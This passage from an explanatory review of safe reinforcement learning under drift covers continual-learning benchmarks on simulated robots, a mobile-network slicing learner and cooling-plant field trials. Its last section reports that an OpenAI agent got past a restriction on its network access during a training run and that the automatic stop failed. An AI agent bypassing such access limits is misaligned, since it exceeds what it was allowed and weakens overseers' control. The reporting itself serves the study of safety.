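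The evidence that EWC prevents forgetting here is weak, because PPO scored 0.242 both with and without it. The 2025 paper had compared PPO+EWC only with CPO and Safe EWC, and found that CPO forgot more on the intact robot. This doesn't show that enforcing a limit causes forgetting, because Lagrangian PPO and CPPO-PID also enforce the limit and forgot about as much as plain PPO. CPO may have forgotten more because it builds on a different base algorithm from the others.

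Safe EWC forgot less than PPO, and Coursey and colleagues suggested in 2025 that it may have settled on a slower, more consistent way of moving. Neither paper reports testing PPO with the same cost penalty but without EWC, so it is unclear whether EWC contributed anything.

They tried adding the cost to the network's training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and got results that matched those of PPO+EWC to the last digit. They suggest that the cost term was too weak. A simpler explanation is that the recorded cost doesn't depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss wouldn't change the gradient used for training.

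The results for Ant show a similar pattern:

| Algorithm | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 ± 414 | 0.022 | 9,181 ± 3,031 |
| CPO | 2,709 ± 118 | 0.303 | 886 ± 86 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2,676 ± 95 | 0.001 | 1,010 ± 369 |
| CPPO-PID | 2,689 ± 93 | 0.013 | 801 ± 83 |
| PPO+EWC | 3,645 ± 332 | 0.008 | 11,062 ± 2,273 |
| Safe EWC | 2,690 ± 72 | 0.051 | 312 ± 66 |
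| CF-EWC | 3,740 ± 266 | 0.006 | 11,209 ± 1,457 |

Here Safe EWC clearly had the lowest cost, with about the same reward as the other three algorithms that take cost into account. The low forgetting figures are misleading because gains on one body offset losses on another, much as safe episodes offset unsafe ones in net violation. When Lagrangian PPO returned to the robot without front legs, its reward was 537 lower than at the end of the previous visit. Its reward was 222 higher on the intact robot and 310 higher on the one without back legs, because the robot was still learning to walk in general. These changes almost cancel out, which is why the average is 0.001.

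### Why a slow robot is safe by default

Both running robots earn reward for moving fast and incur cost for moving too fast. A robot that has learned nothing, or that stumbles because it has just lost a leg, is therefore almost always within its limit. PPO does not account for the limit, yet its total cost on HalfCheetah was only 903 without the front leg and 1,196 without the back leg, compared with 20,007 with the intact body.

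Low cost can be a sign of poor learning. Experience replay had a tenth of PPO's cost on HalfCheetah, but only a quarter of its reward. In the 2025 tests on Ant, PPO+EWC and Safe EWC learned slowly for the first 4 to 5 million steps and couldn't run fast enough to incur much cost. CPO learned to run sooner and so had more opportunities to break the limit.

Many real systems don't fail this safely. A drone that loses a motor may crash, and a server room with a broken fan heats up. The robot tests show whether an algorithm respects a limit once it performs well enough to break it, but not whether it can avoid harm while it still performs poorly in new conditions.

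### The arm that fails its task or tips the mug

A motionless arm is also safe, but a clumsy one can knock over the mug, so poor learning isn't automatically harmless in the third test. Coursey and colleagues measured the share of attempts in which the arm completed its task, and based the forgetting figures on that share:

| Algorithm | Success rate | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
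| CPO | 0.85 ± 0.24 | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.12 ± 0.22 | 0.025 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| PPO+EWC | 0.88 ± 0.17 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 ± 0.24 | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
| CF-EWC | 0.79 ± 0.19 | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

CPPO-PID and Safe EWC had the lowest costs and mostly failed at the tasks. Lagrangian PPO failed almost as often, with a cost not far below CPO's. The low forgetting figures of these three algorithms mean little, because an arm can't forget a task it never learned. Most of the standard deviations for cost are larger than the averages, so even the gap between PPO and CPO is uncertain.

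The settings probably made success harder than necessary. Coursey and colleagues kept the limit of 25 from the running robots, reasoning that a tilt of 25 degrees should be acceptable, but in their formulas the limit applies to the total cost of an episode. Without discounting, a total of 25 over 500 steps is an average tilt of 0.05 degrees, and a mug that lies flat for a single step adds 90 to the cost. Safe EWC also kept its factor of five, chosen in the 2025 paper to balance reward and cost on the running robots. On the arm, that factor subtracts up to 450 from the reward in a single step.

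The more cautious algorithms weren't always safer. On the button task, plain PPO succeeded every time and had the lowest total cost of all seven algorithms, 4,296 ± 6,958. Safe EWC succeeded 39% of the time with a cost of 42,172 ± 30,739, and Lagrangian PPO succeeded 28% of the time with a cost of 121,709 ± 146,814. The variation is large, but one possible reason for PPO's lower cost is that an arm that can reach the button spends less time moving near the mug.

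### What happens to cost just after a change

Coursey and colleagues observed more violations at the start of each new task in the training curves for CPO, PPO+EWC and Safe EWC, even though the limit stayed the same. Repairing HalfCheetah may be riskier than damaging it, because the intact robot can run much faster than the damaged one.

On the arm, CPO's cost jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button. It jumped again when the button task returned later in the run, although the arm had already trained on that task for 2 million steps beside the same kind of mug. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets how to stay safe when the reward changes. The second jump fits this explanation, since CPO should have avoided it if it had retained what it learned earlier.

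Safe EWC showed no such jumps in the same comparison, but it completed far fewer tasks, and an arm that rarely completes a task may have little safe behaviour to lose. HalfCheetah provides better evidence because Safe EWC learned to run there. In the 2025 tests, Safe EWC had higher costs than CPO when it first learned with the intact body, but by the fourth time it trained with that body, it broke the limit less often than CPO.

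In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) found more direct evidence that a network can forget safe behaviour. They trained an agent to cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes, retrained it on a lake with holes in other places, and then tested it on the first lake again. After ordinary retraining, only 10% of its crossings of the first lake were safe. With EWC, 60% were safe. All the agents had learned to cross the second lake perfectly, so testing them only there would not have revealed the forgetting.

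### Remembering old tasks while staying safe in new ones

Coursey and colleagues define a solution as a policy that stays within the limit in the current task and every earlier one, while losing little reward on the earlier ones. These goals conflict when one network must meet them with a single set of weights. CPO changes the weights freely to suit the current task, so it may overwrite what kept the robot safe before. EWC keeps the weights that were important for earlier tasks near their old values, but those weights may need to change for the robot to stay safe with a different body.

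In the spring example, suppose the robot exceeds its limit unless the weight reaches 0.5. With $\lambda F$ = 9, EWC holds the weight at 0.1, so protecting the old skill causes violations in the new task. The conflict grows with each change because the version of EWC in these tests adds a new set of springs after every task. If seven earlier phases each tied the weight to 0 with the same strength, the weight would reach only 1/64.

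EWC also preserves unsafe behaviour. PPO+EWC learned to run above the limit and retained that behaviour, and its total cost on Ant was about 20% higher than plain PPO's. CF-EWC is designed to preserve only safe behaviour, but its costs were close to PPO+EWC's in all three tests. Coursey and colleagues conclude that letting a network forget unsafe behaviour isn't enough, and that future methods need to preserve safe behaviour explicitly.

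SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, calculates a range for every weight such that any network within those ranges chooses a safe action in every dangerous state of the old task. After each training step on the new task, it moves any weight outside its range back to the edge. A strong reward can outweigh EWC's penalty for changing weights, but SafeAdapt keeps the weights within their ranges however strong the reward is. On the frozen lake, every crossing of the first layout remained safe, and the agent still learned the second.

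The proof requires a finite list of states, knowledge of which actions are unsafe in each, and an agent that always picks its most likely action. The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent may fall into any of the new holes while it learns the second lake.

### Known change points and limits on average cost

The benchmark doesn't require agents to detect changes, because Coursey and colleagues assume that the agent knows when each task begins and ends. The EWC variants use this information to save their weights and calculate $F_i$ at the right moment. CPO and Lagrangian PPO don't need it, so the comparison favours EWC. Coursey and colleagues expect subtler changes to be harder to detect but also to require less adaptation, though they didn't test this.

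The limits apply only to expected cost, so individual episodes may exceed them, as they did with the coin-tossing fan controller. None of the algorithms checks each action and replaces unsafe ones as the robot acts.

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained policies in varied simulations and then let them continue learning on a real robot, with a safety constraint and a penalty on changes to important weights. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, the policies adapted with less forgetting and kept average costs under control in the conditions tested, but this may no longer hold if the environment changes again.

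## Learning on equipment in use: mobile networks, cooling plants and software agents

Unlike the simulated robots, real equipment often already has a controller that does the job. It may waste energy or capacity, but operators trust it. A learner can copy this controller at the start and hand control back to it when things go wrong. Liu, Choi and Han (2021), in *OnSlicing*, built such a learner for mobile networks. They didn't prove a bound on violations, but they measured very few while it learned.

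### Sharing a mobile network among three services

A mobile operator can divide one physical network into several virtual ones, called slices, and assign each to a different customer. Each slice gets a share of the radio spectrum, the data links and the computing power, and a contract sets the performance it must deliver. The operator wants to meet every contract with as few resources as possible. OnSlicing managed three slices:

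- An augmented-reality app sent camera images to a server and needed answers within 500 milliseconds on average.
- A video service had to deliver 30 frames per second.
- A remote-control service needed radio links with a reliability of 99.999%.

Each slice has its own learner, which chooses ten settings, such as radio bandwidth and processor share, for every 15-minute period. Its reward is the negative of the resources it uses. Its cost is the fraction by which performance falls short, so video at 20 frames per second instead of 30 has a cost of 0.33. The average cost over a day must not exceed 0.05, so the costs of the day's 96 periods may add up to at most 4.8. The video service could run at 20 frames per second for about 3.6 hours a day without breaking its contract.

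### Copying the old controller and handing back to it

Before a learner controls the network, it trains on records of a rule-based controller until its settings closely match the controller's. This avoids the worst results of early learning. In a comparison, a learner that started from scratch with a fixed penalty reached a violation of more than 30% and used more resources than the rule-based controller for about its first 20,000 steps.

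OnSlicing then improves the copied policy with PPO, the algorithm from the robot tests, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to put a price on cost. The price rises only after a violation, so the learner also checks in every period whether it can afford to continue. A separate neural network estimates how much cost the rule-based controller would add if it took over now and ran for the rest of the day. The estimate has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The rule-based controller takes over until the end of the day if

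$$\text{cost so far}+\mu+\eta\,\sigma\ \ge\ T\,C_{\max},$$

where $T$ is the number of periods, $C_{\max}$ is the limit on the average cost, and $\eta$ sets how cautious the rule is.

Suppose the video slice has accumulated a cost of 3.0 by noon, and the network predicts that the rule-based controller would add 1.0 by midnight, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With $\eta$ = 2, the sum is 3.0 + 1.0 + 2 × 0.4 = 4.8, so the learner hands over to that controller. With $\eta$ = 1, the sum is 4.4, so the learner continues. A learner without this forecast would continue until the accumulated cost itself reached 4.8, and any cost the rule-based controller then added would violate the constraint.

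The rule can still act too late, even with a perfect forecast, because one more period under the learner can add a cost of up to 1 and the rule's only margin for this is the term $\eta\sigma$. The forecasts can also be wrong in situations that the network hasn't seen. In one example from the trial, the cost of the video slice jumped suddenly, and the rule-based controller took over but could not completely prevent a violation.

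The three learners share the same equipment, so together they may request more than it can supply. Scaling down all requests keeps them within capacity, but it led to a violation of 3.66% in a test after learning. OnSlicing instead puts a penalty on requests for each scarce resource and raises it until the requests fit. A neural network adjusts each learner's request in response to the penalties, with the aim of preserving the slice's performance. This method had no violations in the same test and needed fewer than two rounds of adjustment on average.

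### Violations during the trial

Liu and colleagues also ran versions of OnSlicing without some of its safeguards. The table gives averages over the whole learning phase:

| Version | Resources used | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Full OnSlicing | 29.1% | 0.06% |
| Hands over only after breaking the limit | 30.8% | 0.33% |
| Never hands over | 29.6% | 2.94% |
| Full OnSlicing with large random errors in the forecast | 52.9% | 1.03% |

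Handing over control accounts for most of the difference, since copying and penalizing costs without it left a violation of 2.94%. The paper counts a violation when a slice's accumulated cost exceeds its limit, but it doesn't specify whether the percentages are the share of days with a violation or the average size of the excess. Each epoch of 1,000 steps between progress reports covers about ten days for each of the three slices, so a single day with a violation would be about 3% of the total. Yet the highest spike during learning was 1%. Unless the researchers smoothed the curve, the percentages probably measure the size of the excess.

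In a test after learning, OnSlicing used 20.2% of the resources, compared with 52.2% for the rule-based controller. Liu and colleagues highlight this 61.3% saving. Neither system broke a contract in the test. During learning, OnSlicing saved less, about 44% relative to the rule-based controller's use in the later test. OnRL, an earlier online learner that they adapted for comparison, used 23.1% of the resources after learning, with a violation of 15.4%.

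Liu and colleagues don't give the total length of the trial, but their other figures limit it. Each step represents 15 minutes of network time and takes five seconds in the laboratory. The learners usually settled in fewer than 100 epochs, or 100,000 steps, which take at most 139 hours, just under six days. A network that changed its settings every 15 minutes would need almost three years for the same number of steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learning in an operating network could take weeks or even months.

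### Varying traffic is not the same as drift

The testbed used real base stations and phones, but no customers depended on it. A Faraday cage shielded the phones from outside interference, and the researchers generated the traffic from recorded phone use in the Italian province of Trento. Demand rose and fell over the day, and each learner could see the time and the recent traffic. A fixed policy can handle this variation, but it might not handle drift, such as a new version of the app that sends larger images. Liu and colleagues expect their learners to adapt to new traffic patterns, but didn't test this.

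The version with random forecast errors gives some idea of how outdated forecasts might affect the system. Its violation was 17 times that of the full system, and it used as many resources as the rule-based controller. However, random errors go in both directions, and one high forecast is enough to make the learner hand over for the rest of the day. Outdated forecasts may instead be consistently too low. The learner would then hand over too late, and extra resource use might not reveal the problem.

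Like the quadcopter's backup controller, the older controller helps only if it can still meet the limit. In a separate test with restricted radio settings, OnSlicing had no violations on the 5G network but averaged 0.66% violations on the slower 4G network, which lacked the bandwidth for peak traffic.

### Cooling plants with a different controller every other day

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a reinforcement learning algorithm called BCOOLER on two cooling plants that people relied on. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers were from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane. Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number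 of pumps, to minimise energy use.

BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on later sensor readings. It could check the limits on settings exactly before acting, but the limits on readings required a forecast. Ten neural networks predicted the highest or lowest value that each constrained sensor would reach in the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit $u$, BCOOLER considered a combination of settings only if

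$$\mu+\sigma\le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C) and the average prediction is 44.2 °F. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the settings pass. If it is 1.0, they don't.

BCOOLER explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, by favouring settings with uncertain but promising energy use. It chose only among settings that had passed the safety check. Hand-written rules set the number of chillers running, because chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the forecasts covered only 15 minutes.

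Disagreement among the networks is a weaker safeguard than the confidence intervals in the earlier theorems. All ten networks train on the same data and differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they receive the data. If those data are out of date, the networks may all make the same wrong prediction.

### Limits that contradicted each other

The researchers drew up the list of limits with Trane and the buildings' managers, who had never had to state their requirements so precisely. A manager can easily judge whether a situation is acceptable, but listing every unacceptable situation in advance is much harder, and several problems emerged only during operation.

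Some limits conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no permissible settings. Others ruled out settings that the existing rule-based controller used, and the team relaxed them. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers broke them. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to correct these. In theorems about CMDPs, the costs and their thresholds are given, but people were still revising them while BCOOLER was running.

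The rule-based controller also served as the backup. The plant returned to it automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permissible settings. The researchers and Trane could each switch BCOOLER off, but only Trane could switch it back on. The automatic switch for violations happened only after a limit had been broken, whereas OnSlicing tries to switch to its backup while the day's limit can still be met.

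### What the cooling trials measured

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller alternated daily, and the researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. They left out the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trials as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

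The evidence on safety is less precise. Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER met the limits on sensor readings about as often as the rule-based controller. They show the rates for one site in a chart but don't give an overall violation rate. They also couldn't test the safeguards separately, because the weather and the equipment changed too much to compare different versions within three months.

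The trials took place as the weather changed between warm and cool seasons. BCOOLER saved less in hot weather with heavy demand, when the equipment was running close to its maximum and BCOOLER had fewer options. The safety margin is also likely to be smallest in these conditions, so a trial over a full summer would have been a harder test.

### Dirty pipes and drifting sensors

Cooling plants change in several ways. Dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and a cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensors slowly lose their calibration until a technician resets them. During the trials, engineers also made several changes to the software that passed BCOOLER's settings to the equipment. In cold weather, a plant may be able to cool water without running the chillers' compressors, which requires different settings and limits. BCOOLER handled this switch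 by ignoring the settings that didn't apply.

For the other changes, it relied mainly on daily retraining. But it kept its earlier data from the trial, and each day added only about 300 data points. After a month it had around 10,000, so the first full day under new conditions would make up about 3% of the training data. The researchers also checked the data for faulty readings, but they describe no method for detecting drift or discarding outdated data.

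They left out the records from the rule-based controller, although these were about ten times as plentiful. Those records varied too little to be much use for learning about other settings, as was also the case with SPIN's trusted policy.

Drift could turn one of BCOOLER's useful discoveries into a violation. The 45 °F limit applied to a sensor in a shared pipe, and the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which kept the shared pipe at 45 °F and avoided unnecessary cooling. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F, two degrees over the limit, until the networks learned the new relationship. Luo and colleagues don't report such a violation, but their data show a sudden jump after someone recalibrated the chiller sensors.

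### Few recent trials count violations during learning

Trials in real buildings are still uncommon, and few have a published count of constraint violations. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had used a real building. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) found four earlier field tests in homes, lasting 43 days in total.

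In a month-long trial in an occupied house in Indiana, the learner first imitated past heating data and then adapted while it controlled the heat pump. It saved 20.9% of the heating energy compared with a constant temperature setting, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6% to 38.3%. The occupants complained of discomfort three times, once soon after the start and twice around the middle. Complaints are a crude measure of violations, but their timing suggests that the risk didn't end with the first few days of adaptation. A conventional controller with a fixed model of the house saved 18.1% and kept the occupants acceptably comfortable.

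Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a more cautious arrangement. Their learner for hotel cooling retrains every night on a small computer in the building. So far it has run only in shadow mode, recording the valve positions it would choose for 104 cooling units without applying them. It therefore can't cause violations, but nobody can observe how the rooms would respond to its choices either. The rules for a later live trial would give it control automatically once its predicted violation rate is below 40%, and would remove it if the measured rate reached 60%. An operator who wanted violations to stay rare would need much stricter thresholds.

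In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a circuit board. A neural network estimates the risk of each proposed movement and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or the evidence too weak, a recovery policy trained beforehand on 200 human demonstrations takes over and moves the arm to a safer position.

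Each method had three training sessions of three hours:

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 ± 7 | 71% |
| Recovery based on a conventional risk estimate | 35 ± 3 | 68% |
| SEVI | 15 ± 4 | 83% |

Even with SEVI, the arm had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu don't claim a formal guarantee. When they tested the risk estimator with unfamiliar objects on the table and different cable layouts, the share of unsafe attempts it detected fell from 82% to 57%. This test didn't include further learning, so it doesn't show how many unsafe events would occur if conditions changed during training. It does show that a safeguard can become much less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where it is most needed.

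### A training run that OpenAI stopped

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can also learn by trial and error. In September 2026, the AI company OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a restriction on its network access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stated that the reward already penalised this behaviour, unlike in cases where exploration breaks limits that the reward doesn't express. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. None of the violation bounds described earlier covers such a run, because their proofs require a manageable list of states and actions or a known mathematical form for the costs. Many also limit only total violations over many episodes,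 whereas OpenAI ended this run and paused other training of its most capable models after a single incident.
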